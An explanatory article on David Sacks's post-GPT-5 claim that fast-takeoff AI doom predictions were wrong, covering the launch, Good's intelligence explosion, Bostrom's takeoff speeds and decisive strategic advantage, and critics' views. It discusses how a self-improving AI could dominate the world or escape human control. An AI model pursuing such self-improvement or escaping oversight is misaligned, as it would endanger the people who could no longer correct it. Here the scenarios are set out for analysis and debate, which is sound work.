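# David Sacks's claim, after the GPT-5 launch, that AI doom predictions were wrong

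## The GPT-5 launch and the idea of a fast takeoff

On Saturday 9 August 2025 David Sacks, an investor and then President Donald Trump's special adviser for artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency, wrote on the social network X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Two days earlier OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, had released its long-awaited model GPT-5. The post drew attention because a White House official was saying, so soon after the launch, that one side of a long argument about the dangers of AI was mistaken.

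"Doomer" is a dismissive word for people who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction; a more neutral word is "pessimist". Sacks wrote that the pessimists had expected the leading AI to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence", but that rival companies' best models were scoring about the same on tests. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted Sacks's full text on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks refers only to "the latest releases of AI models" and never names GPT-5. The link comes from the date and from readers such as Cowen, who brought up GPT-5 directly below the text.

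Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal. In August 2025 he was a partner in the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and, as Axios noted in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, a co-host of the *All-In* podcast. Trump had picked him in December 2024 for a new post to "guide policy" on AI and cryptocurrency. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, described him as one of Trump's most prominent Silicon Valley fundraisers. They also reported that he would be a "special government employee", a temporary status limited to 130 days' service a year.

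Sacks had a formal role in making policy. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed on 23 January, gave him, as special adviser, the assistant for science and technology and the national security adviser 180 days to draft an action plan for American "global AI dominance". It also required them to review everything federal agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and identify anything that stood in the way of that aim, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. The White House published the action plan on 23 July, seventeen days before Sacks's post.

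Sacks also had business interests in AI. His firm, Craft Ventures, had invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* that the firm moved to divest its stakes in xAI and Meta when Sacks began advising the White House. But in a letter to Sacks published in September, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress objected that he was still a general partner at Craft, and that the White House had waived ethics restrictions to let him keep investments in industries he could affect (Senator Warren's office, 2025).

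Nor had he always been so relaxed about OpenAI's ambitions. The company's stated mission is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's nightmare*, reported that Sacks had once tweeted that there was "something unsettling" about this mission and that, if it might actually succeed, it was "a reason for concern". He reportedly deleted the tweets later. (He left the adviser's post in March 2026, when his 130 days ran out, and according to The Daily Signal became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers.)

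### The launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 more than two years after GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged high expectations. In late July he said on a podcast that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he did not understand, and that he "felt useless relative to the AI", as Business Today reported in *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions* (2025). He promoted the launch with a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, according to a Bloomberg column cited in The Week's *GPT-5*. On 6 August he told journalists that using the model "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic". He also called it a "significant step" towards AGI, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (2025).

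OpenAI also released two open-weight models that week, on 5 August. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of such models, and these were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, a recent OpenAI reasoning model, on core reasoning tests and could run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes of memory. Sacks, who calls such models "open source", praised the release in his post. It is the only OpenAI product he alludes to directly.

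GPT-5 followed on 7 August. It was a set of models of different strength. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions and a slower "thinking" model for hard ones, which uses extra computing time to reason before it answers. A program called a router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions took over. Subscribers to the most expensive plan also got GPT-5 pro, which reasons for even longer. OpenAI said it planned to merge these abilities into a single model in the near future.

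The router determined which model answered a user's request, and on the first day it failed. Altman explained the next day, in a post that the software developer Willison (2025) copied to his blog, that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action "for a chunk of the day", so "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Requests that should have gone to the reasoning model had gone to the weaker one. Meanwhile, users were posting examples of the new model miscounting the letter b in "blueberry" and mislabelling the parts of a bicycle.

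OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models from ChatGPT at the same time, without notice. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes release notes that list eight of these models, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Developers who used the models through OpenAI's API kept access. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some treated it as a friend. On 8 August Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and by 12 August it was back in the model menu by default for all of them.

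Two days later, Altman told a group of reporters over dinner in San Francisco, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Roytburg 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, citing The Verge). Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, by a journalist who was there, quotes him as saying "definitely screwed some things up" and calls the episode the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. The journalist thought GPT-5 was clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding, creative writing and other tasks. Altman said that API revenue had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch.

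Anger at losing GPT-4o and a broken router both affected the mood in which people read Sacks's post, but neither is evidence about the pace of AI progress. Some of the disappointment did concern GPT-5's ability. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, said that each earlier step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been "a massive jump" and that this one was "not noticeably better". But it matters which GPT-5 model a person had used. Axios, in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), judged that the fast model was not nearly as much of a leap as the reasoning one. Altman also told the reporters at dinner that OpenAI had better models which it lacked the computing capacity to offer, so comparing products on sale gives only a rough guide to how far each company has got.

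### From AGI to a fast takeoff

The theory that Sacks thought events had refuted is much older than OpenAI, and it has several parts.

The idea of a fast takeoff starts with AGI, a term with no agreed definition. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) traces it to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. In the early 2000s the researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised the term for an AI that could learn to reliably do any cognitive task that a competent human can. Others require an AI to match the best human expert in every field. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might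 pass for a competent office worker well before it matched the best physicist, so two people can disagree about whether AGI is near while expecting the same machines.

Superintelligence is a later stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the source of much of the subject's vocabulary, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

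An argument published in 1965 by the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, connects the two. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. The loop can begin before AI is as capable as Good's machine, since an AI that does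 a tenth of the research already helps a little to produce better AI.

Good gave no speed for the explosion, and his argument does not supply one. It shows that a better machine could build a better successor, but not how long the building would take, nor whether each improvement would be harder to find than the one before. Bostrom put this into a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

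Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Suppose the AI does all the work itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and growth is explosive. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out, and intelligence increases by the same amount in each period. Recursive self-improvement can therefore produce anything from steady progress to an explosion. Much of the dispute about takeoff is about recalcitrance, particularly how quickly good ideas run out and how much research has to wait for experiments and computer chips, however clever the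 researcher is.

"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, which leaves time for new laws and institutions. A moderate one takes months or years, so people could respond, though hastily. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, so people would have to rely on preparations they had already made. Later writers often use "fast takeoff" a little more loosely, to mean a jump within days to months, which is the sense relevant to Sacks's claim.

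Bostrom also argued that the speed of a takeoff affects how much power the leading project gains. If a project is three months ahead of its nearest rival and its takeoff lasts a week, it will have a superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins. It may then gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. If the takeoff lasts twenty years, a three-month lead matters little, and several projects will probably go through it at the same time. He thought a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

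### Three questions

People arguing over Sacks's post conflate three questions that are separate in this theory: how soon AGI arrives, how fast AI improves afterwards, and whether one developer ends up far ahead of the others.

The answers can vary almost independently. AGI might arrive in 2027 and take two decades to become superintelligence, or arrive in 2060 and take a week, so someone who expects AGI late may still fear a fast takeoff. The size of the lead depends on takeoff speed, as Bostrom argued, but also on other factors. One developer could get far ahead during a slow takeoff if it bought most of the world's computing power or if a government merged its rivals into it. Several developers could stay level during a fast takeoff if they began it within days of each other or could copy each other's work.

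Sacks wrote that the pessimists' predictions were "predicated on a 'rapid take-off' to AGI", after which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and quickly become superintelligent. In Bostrom's usage, a takeoff begins at about human level, whereas Sacks's phrase "to AGI" implies that it ends there, or at least passes through that level. Lichtenberg's article for Fortune also describes the idea as a sudden takeoff to AGI.

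If a takeoff starts from AGI, there was no takeoff to observe yet in August 2025. Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI", said after the launch that GPT-5 was nowhere near it, and Sacks himself called AGI "overhyped" in his post. Before AGI exists, people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one can both predict gradually improving products. Their forecasts can still differ, because AI that does part of the research should already speed up progress somewhat, but the large difference is in what they expect after AGI. The similar test scores that Sacks pointed to are direct evidence about whether any developer was far ahead that summer, at least among released models. They are evidence about the speed of a takeoff only through Bostrom's link between speed and lead, and are hardly evidence at all about when AGI will arrive.

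## What Sacks wrote, claim by claim

Similar test scores were only part of Sacks's evidence. His post, headed "A BEST CASE SCENARIO FOR AI?", runs to 600 words by Axios's count, and Marginal Revolution carries it in full. He began with a prediction that he thought had failed, then discussed the state of the AI market and finished with what AI means for workers. Test scores can settle some of his claims, but others depend on future events or on what a reader values.

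| Kind of statement | What Sacks wrote, in brief |
|---|---|
| Observation | Rival models score about the same; companies keep overtaking one another; models are specialising; five American companies compete at the frontier; people have to prompt AI models and check their output |
| Inference | No fast takeoff is happening; the pessimists were wrong; predictions of mass job loss are "overhyped" |
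| Forecast | Open-weight models will probably have a major role; many specialised applications will probably share the profits; if AI leads to a dystopia, the likeliest cause is an alliance of companies and the state |
| Value judgement | The competition is "healthy"; it is good that it helps America "win the AI race"; the whole situation is "Goldilocks" |

### The argument against a takeoff

Sacks didn't name anyone who had predicted a fast takeoff or give a date by which it was supposed to happen. He wrote that "we are seeing the opposite" and listed three observations.

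Sacks first claimed that the leading models "are clustering around similar performance benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. He cited no particular benchmark or scores. Later that month, in the All-In Podcast's *AI Bubble Pops, Zuck Freezes Hiring, Newsom’s 2028 Surge, Russia/Ukraine Endgame*, his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya said that new models tend to "overfit" benchmarks, which means that they do better on the tests than their general ability warrants. If every company tunes its models for the same tests, models with similar scores may still differ in other abilities.

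Sacks also observed that companies "continue to leapfrog each other with their latest versions", and added in brackets that this "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". Leapfrogging is better evidence against rapid take-off than clustering is, because it happens over time. If the leader's advantage compounded, its rivals should find it harder and harder to overtake. Scores can be similar at one moment even if one company is about to pull away.

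He also wrote that models were becoming "increasingly specialized in personality, modes, coding and math", when a takeoff should have produced one "all-knowing" model. On the podcast he said that Anthropic was very good at coding and Google at video, while Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a different personality from ChatGPT. These are fairly small differences. New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), a blog post that welcomed his argument, remarked that all the companies were working in the same region of a much larger space of possible designs. Specialisation is also weak evidence against a takeoff, because coding is one of the skills an AI would need to improve itself, and a company that specialised in it might be the most likely to start that self-improvement.

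The whole argument can be set out like this:

1. If a fast takeoff were happening, one company's model would be far ahead of the others.
2. No company's model is far ahead.
3. So no fast takeoff is happening.
4. The pessimists predicted that one would be happening by now.
5. So the pessimists were wrong.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The argument depends most on the claim that a takeoff would put one company far ahead, because without it the test scores aren't evidence about takeoff. Sacks asserted this claim in his bracketed remark about leapfrogging but did not argue for it. His post leaves out the premise about timing. Without that premise, the argument shows only that a takeoff had not begun by August 2025, so someone who expects one in 2030 could accept all of it.

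Sacks partly filled this gap on the podcast. He said that throughout 2023 "the dominant narrative in AI" was that AGI was two to three years away. He again didn't attribute this to any particular forecaster. That timeline points to 2025 or 2026, so even on his own account the predicted period had not quite ended. He also improved the premise about the lead. He said that on a path *towards* a takeoff, the top one or two models would be "increasing the distance" between themselves and the rest. In this version, a widening lead is an early sign of takeoff, so its absence is some evidence against a future takeoff.

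Sacks then conceded that AI was still improving, a point that people who quote him often leave out. "None of this is to gainsay the progress," he wrote, and he praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" across the leading companies. He considered this great engineering but no reason for "apocalyptic pronouncements". His next line, "Oppenheimer has left the building", refers to the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Sacks meant that comparisons between AI and the bomb were out of date.

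### The "Goldilocks" situation

Lichtenberg took Sacks's use of "Goldilocks" to mean a middle position in the debate about AI's future, between Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But the five points that follow in the post are about who makes AI, who sells it and who does the work, not how fast it improves. Before listing them, Sacks warned that the AI race "is highly dynamic so this could change". He presented all five as features of "the current situation", but two of them begin "There is likely to be" and are forecasts.

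**Five American companies.** Sacks counted "5 major American companies vigorously competing on frontier models". Lichtenberg pointed out that it was unclear which five Sacks meant, and listed eight candidates. The most likely five are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, since Sacks mentioned the first four on the podcast as makers of specialised models and credited Meta in the post for its open-weight work.

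Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan to explain why this competition made people safer. Srinivasan's essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* contrasts a single all-powerful model (monotheistic AI) with many strong models from rival groups (polytheistic AI), and argues that the world already has the second. Because the rivals' abilities have converged, he expects "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions", meaning people whose abilities an AI amplifies, rather than one dominant AGI that will turn everyone into "paperclips/pillars of salt". In the Book of Genesis, Lot's wife becomes a pillar of salt. The paperclips come from a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous, in which a very capable AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world, including people, to make more.

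Srinivasan inferred the balance of power from the convergence he saw around him, so there is no reason to expect the balance to last if the convergence ends. He seems to have recognised this. Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* (2025), a shorter version of his list from June, ends with the caveat that "all this could change" if AI that can prompt, verify and replicate itself in the physical world "really gets going". He thought open research questions still prevented this. Sacks left out the caveat, though it describes something close to the takeoff he believed events had refuted.

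**No monopoly.** "So far," Sacks wrote, "we have avoided a monopolistic outcome" in which a single entity holds all the power. He feared a runaway AI less than he feared "a marriage of corporate and state power" like the one he saw in the Twitter Files, which he considered the most likely dystopia. The Twitter Files were internal documents about how the company had decided which posts and accounts to restrict, and about its dealings with government officials. Musk gave them to selected journalists after he bought Twitter in 2022. Sacks worried that a government could use technology companies' "Trust & Safety" departments, which enforce their rules on content, to censor and control people.

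He gave some of the background on the podcast, where he described an interview with Senator Eric Schmitt, who had sued the Biden administration as attorney general of Missouri. Sacks said that the lawsuit had exposed a "censorship apparatus" which the administration ran through social media companies, on COVID and many other issues. (The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had acted unlawfully.)

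Sacks reasoned that "multiple strong private sector players" make such an alliance harder. This is plausible, since a government has to win over several companies instead of one, and customers can leave a company that gives in. But the social networks in his own example were competitors too, and on his account the government still censored people through them. He wrote only that an alliance "gets harder", though, not that competition prevents it.

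Sacks also has a different fear from the many pessimists who worry about an AI that does not do what its owners want. In his dystopia, the AI does exactly what its owners want, and the danger comes from who they are working with.

**Open-weight models.** Sacks expected "a major role for open source", his term for open-weight models. He wrote that they offer "80-90% of the capability at 10-20% of the cost", which would attract customers who care more about price, control and customisation than about having the best model. He gave no source for these figures, and it is unclear what 80% of a capability means. A model that scores 80% as high as its rival on a test might suit one customer's job and be useless for another's. Sacks added that China had "gone all-in" on such models and that he would like more American companies to make them. This is as close as the post comes to a recommendation,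 and he addressed it to companies rather than lawmakers.

**Specialised applications.** Sacks predicted a division of labour between general-purpose models and "specific verticalized applications", which are products built on those models for a single industry or task. The applications would do the "last mile" work of making a general ability useful in a particular business. A single superintelligence would therefore not capture all the value, and startups would have plenty to do. Sacks called this "great news for the startup ecosystem", in which his own firm invests. The prediction fits a market with several similar models, because an application's maker can switch suppliers if one raises its prices. But it is about who makes money, and it could come true whether or not the underlying models were dangerous.

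**Humans and AI.** In the last of his five points, Sacks wrote that AI models "are still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", the measure of success that a system tries to maximise. He added that people have to give a model context, prompt it heavily, verify its output and repeat the process before it creates much value for a business. He again cited Srinivasan, who says that AI works "middle-to-middle" and not end-to-end, meaning that people still do the start and end of a task. For example, a lawyer who wants a contract decides what it has to achieve and describes the deal, the AI writes a draft, and the lawyer checks it for mistakes.

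Srinivasan concludes that the bottlenecks, and therefore the spending, will move to the two ends of the work, prompting and checking. Benzinga quotes him explaining that checking is harder because prompting is only typing, while "for anything subtle, you need to read the code or text deeply". He expects this shift to create many new jobs, such as proving that an AI's output is right or that a piece of work came from a human.

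Sacks had used the idea before GPT-5 launched, so this part of his case cannot have come from disappointment with the model. ForkLog reproduces a post from 3 August, four days before the launch, in which he wrote that the "AI job loss narrative is overhyped" because people still had to prompt and verify AI models.

In the post of 9 August he reached the same conclusion, that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". But he combined two different claims, that AI does not choose its own goals and that it needs a lot of supervision. Only the need for supervision protects jobs, and that need may change with every new model. Employees do not usually choose their employer's goals either, so an AI that could do a whole job from one instruction could replace a worker without setting its own goals. Srinivasan's essay is more careful on both points. It describes the agents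 of the time as unable to set "complex" goals, which is a weaker claim than "zero", and it allows that someone may overcome these limits.

Sacks ended more modestly than he began. He wrote that the latest releases "show that model capabilities are more decentralized than many predicted", but that there was "no guarantee that this continues". He said the market might narrow to a few companies "once the investment super-cycle ends", meaning once investors stop putting such enormous sums into AI and the weaker companies can no longer pay for new models. This would be ordinary business consolidation, with no self-improving AI involved. So Sacks accepted that the market could concentrate without a takeoff, though he denied that a takeoff could happen without one company getting far ahead.

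### What Sacks left out

Sacks did not name GPT-5, and his argument did not need it, since one company's model cannot show that several companies are about even. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* still cited his post as a sign of how the launch might affect policymakers. Sacks did not support or oppose any law in the post.

More importantly, Sacks addressed the pessimists' argument about how suddenly a superintelligence might appear, but not their argument about whether people could control it. If five companies reach superintelligence together over ten years, each still has to make its own system do what people want, and the rivalry between them does not show that any of them can. Srinivasan's balance of power does not settle the matter, because it assumes that every AI stays on the side of the humans it is paired with.

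In the paperclip story, people give the AI its objective, and the disaster happens because the AI pursues it far more single-mindedly than they intended. Sacks's remark about objective functions is therefore not enough to rule out such a disaster, since a machine with no aims of its own could still cause one.

### His other remarks that August

Musk replied to the post, and Axios reported that Sacks then added a "mea culpa". Sacks was probably apologising for the post's length, since Axios mentioned the apology alongside a joke about his "600-word broadside" and a plug for "Smart Brevity", its name for its own clipped style. He did not give up the argument, and repeated it on his podcast later that month.

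On 14 August Sacks addressed a different worry, "AI psychosis", meaning delusions that people develop during long conversations with chatbots. In the All-In Podcast's *AI Psychosis, America’s Broken Social Fabric, Trump Takes Over DC Police*, he compared this worry to "the moral panic that was created over social media". He thought chatbots were mostly a "relatively benign outlet" for problems people already had, although he granted that they might do some harm. His main evidence was a psychiatrist's comment in *Time* that a chatbot was unlikely to induce psychosis in someone with no other risk factors. That leaves open whether a chatbot could induce it in someone who has them. Sacks's scepticism thus extended beyond takeoff to harms people were already reporting.

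The episode about a week later is closer to what many readers had taken the post to mean. This time Sacks named GPT-5. He said that many people had expected "this huge breakthrough" and that the model, although it was progress, "fell short of these lofty expectations". He also called AI development "more evolutionary rather than revolutionary", a judgement about pace that he had not made in the post. He now also criticised utopian predictions, saying that they rested on the same "fantastical" idea of AI as the dystopian ones. AI shares had just fallen, by about 10% on his estimate, and he welcomed this as "a healthy correction" in a boom that he expected to continue.

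Sacks also said that exaggerated fears had caused a "policy backlash", with a thousand bills going through state legislatures. He cited California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. He argued that because AI was turning out to be "a more normal technology race", people could apply "a more normal logic" to both policy and investment. He did not say which rules would still be justified under that logic.

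## Who agreed with him, and for what reasons

Several well-known people agreed with Sacks that the extreme forecasts had failed, but few relied on his argument about competition. Some had reasons that would have held even if GPT-5 had been a major success, and one of them wanted the regulation that Sacks's colleagues opposed.

### Cowen and Krishnan

Below Sacks's text on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that he was "quite pleased" with GPT-5 but that it counted against the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian". He also found the replies to Sacks on X "rather unconvincing".

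It makes sense to group the two extremes together. People who expect AI to cure most diseases within a few years and people who expect it to kill everyone often imagine much the same machine, but disagree about what it will do. Both predictions require AI to become far more capable very quickly, so a good but unsurprising model is mild evidence against both. It is hardly any evidence against a version in which the rapid progress starts years later.

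Cowen did not share Sacks's view that AGI was "overhyped", at least not in the usual sense. In April 2025 he had written on the same blog that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was already AGI. He could still reject both extremes because he expects institutions, regulations and people's habits to slow the effects of even very capable AI.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, worked under Sacks and had previously been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. After the launch he wrote on X that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Opinion in Silicon Valley was already moving toward his view. Altman had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August, Goldman reported, he was saying that the term was not useful.

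Krishnan didn't say what he meant by "imminent". If he meant within a year, GPT-5 was reasonable evidence for his view, since a company close to building AGI would probably have had something more impressive to release. If he meant within five years, no model released in 2025 could have proved the forecast wrong.

Sacks promised to write about the subject separately, but he seems not to have published a fuller argument. He did recommend work by other people, including Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said in an October interview that AGI was at least a decade away. According to Fortune (2025), Karpathy also warned that companies were exaggerating the abilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. "Overall, the models are not there," he said.

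Krishnan also recommended *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Karpathy. Patel points out that AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A human employee doesn't need to rehearse every program in advance. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But a company might teach its model Excel because customers will pay for that skill now, even if it expects later models to learn it by themselves.

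Neither Karpathy's argument nor Patel's depends on how good GPT-5 was. They are better support for Krishnan's conclusion than the launch he seemed to have in mind, though they make AGI soon look unlikely and do not prove it wrong. (In June 2026 Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reported that he would leave at the end of the month to start an outside institution for AI policy.)

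Nvidia's newsroom account and Marc Benioff, the head of the business software company Salesforce, also applauded Sacks's post. Both companies had a commercial interest in his argument. Nvidia gains if governments treat AI as an ordinary industry and let the company export its chips freely, and Salesforce sells the kind of specialised applications that Sacks expected to earn a share of the profits. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but don't make them false. Nvidia could also benefit from the opposite view, since a customer who thought superintelligence was close might buy even more chips.

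### The charge of moving the date

Antonio García Martínez, a technology entrepreneur who wrote the Silicon Valley memoir *Chaos Monkeys*, compared the pessimists to cult leaders who announce a date for the end of the world and move it when the day passes. The comparison is rude, but it raises the fair question of what the pessimists would accept as evidence that they were wrong.

People close to the pessimists have also asked when a revised forecast becomes a repeated mistake. Many pessimists belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and a post on the movement's forum, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, discusses the question. Its example is the forecasting site Metaculus, where the predicted date for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 in less than a year. The post defends revising a forecast in principle but criticises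 Elon Musk for repeatedly postponing his own. It offers no rule for telling a reasonable revision from a repeated mistake, and recommends rethinking the forecast from the beginning after each postponement.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. AGI is then as likely as not to arrive within about six and a half years. If a year passes without AGI and the forecaster still believes the 10%, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived moves back by a year, though nobody has made a mistake. Twenty years without AGI would still count against the forecast. On the forecaster's own figures, that had only a 12% chance of happening, so the 10% would look much too high.

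A forecaster who states odds in advance can therefore lose credibility gradually, unlike a cult leader who claims certainty. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports such odds from two researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent pessimist, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%.

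If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as exactly 50%, he gives a 50% chance that 2029 will begin without such AIs, and Erdil gives an 80% chance. If that happens, a listener who had trusted the two men equally should lower their confidence in Kokotajlo from 50% to 38%, because 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8) is about 0.38. If the AIs do arrive, it should rise to 71%. One miss should therefore reduce trust in a forecaster without eliminating it, while four misses on similar odds would reduce the listener's confidence to about 13%. Kokotajlo's forecasts can also be checked sooner, since he expects superintelligence in 2027.

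The pessimists' other main claim, that people may be unable to control a superintelligence, has no date, so a missed deadline can't refute it. Years of experience with systems that were clearly more capable than their overseers and still did what the overseers wanted would count strongly against it, but getting that evidence would be dangerous if the pessimists are right.

### Marcus and the limits of scaling

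Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, gave the most technical reasons for thinking AGI was not close. He was not an ally of the White House. On the day Sacks posted, Marcus published a newsletter, *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, which called the model "just the latest incremental advance". He judged it barely better than xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and noted that it did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles.

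Marcus (2025) argued against scaling, the idea that companies can reach AGI by training models on ever more data with ever more hardware. His New York Times essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, calls this a hypothesis drawn from past trends, not a law of nature. As evidence that the trend was ending, he wrote that Grok 4 was only moderately better than Grok 2 despite receiving 100 times as much training, and that Meta's very large Llama 4 had disappointed most people. He thought GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam", but critics objected that it was not a much larger model and so could hardly test the idea.

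The computer scientist Cal Newport described what might have gone wrong. Companies first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then refine it for particular kinds of task, a step called post-training. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport writes that larger pretraining runs produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the gains later shrank and companies turned to post-training. He compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On his account, the models of 2025 were improving at specific tasks, such as coding, without the broad leaps of earlier years.

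Marcus thinks the problem is more fundamental than a shortage of data or chips. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models, generalise poorly beyond the examples they learned from. For instance, a program that has learned only the patterns in its examples may fail to add longer numbers, which a child who understands carrying can do. In his newsletter he cited a new Arizona State University study, which found that models' step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike those in their training. He said this was true of even the latest models, but the researchers had tested small models they trained themselves, so the study alone doesn't show that GPT-5 has the same weakness.

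His remedy is "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with older methods that apply explicit rules. He also wants systems to keep an internal model of the world and to start with some built-in concepts, such as time, space and causality.

Marcus held these views before GPT-5. In 2022, before GPT-4 came out, he declared that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and he argued against pure scaling again in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), six months before GPT-5. García Martínez's question applies to him too, since AI improved a great deal after 2022. His emphasis has since changed, and *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) is mainly about money. He allows that models may be getting more reliable, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions companies are investing.

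Marcus agreed with Sacks that the companies were closely matched, but he drew a gloomier conclusion than Sacks, who saw this as a sign of healthy competition. In his newsletter, Marcus wrote that OpenAI no longer had "anything like a clear technical lead". He also reported that, on the night of the launch, traders on the betting site Polymarket cut OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August from 75% to 14% within an hour. He thought the companies were using similar methods and data, so they ran into the same obstacle, and none of them could keep a lead or charge high prices for long.

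Marcus did not think AGI was a distant fantasy either. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked him about a range of 4 to 15 years, Marcus answered that they might agree on 8 to 15, or roughly 2033 to 2040. He considered four years "awfully unlikely". Many people would call even 2033 soon, especially if they have to write laws or plan a career.

Marcus and the White House also disagreed about regulation. In his New York Times essay, he complained that AI companies faced "almost zero regulation" and asked for laws on harms such as deepfakes, cybercrime and damage to mental health. These are harms from existing systems, so his case for rules doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Two weeks later, Krishnan compared AI to the internet in the 1990s and warned that heavy rules could stifle it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). He saw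 a role for government in testing standards but did not want California to set the rules. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he measured success in the AI race by "market share".

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general case for gradual change in April 2025, almost four months before GPT-5. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both changed the world. They object to both utopian and dystopian visions of AI for treating it as something close to a separate species.

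They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower steps that follow, in which companies turn the methods into useful products, people adopt the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. Electric motors did little for factories at first, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around them, which took decades. In this view, even if a much better model appeared tomorrow, most of the economy would still take years to change.

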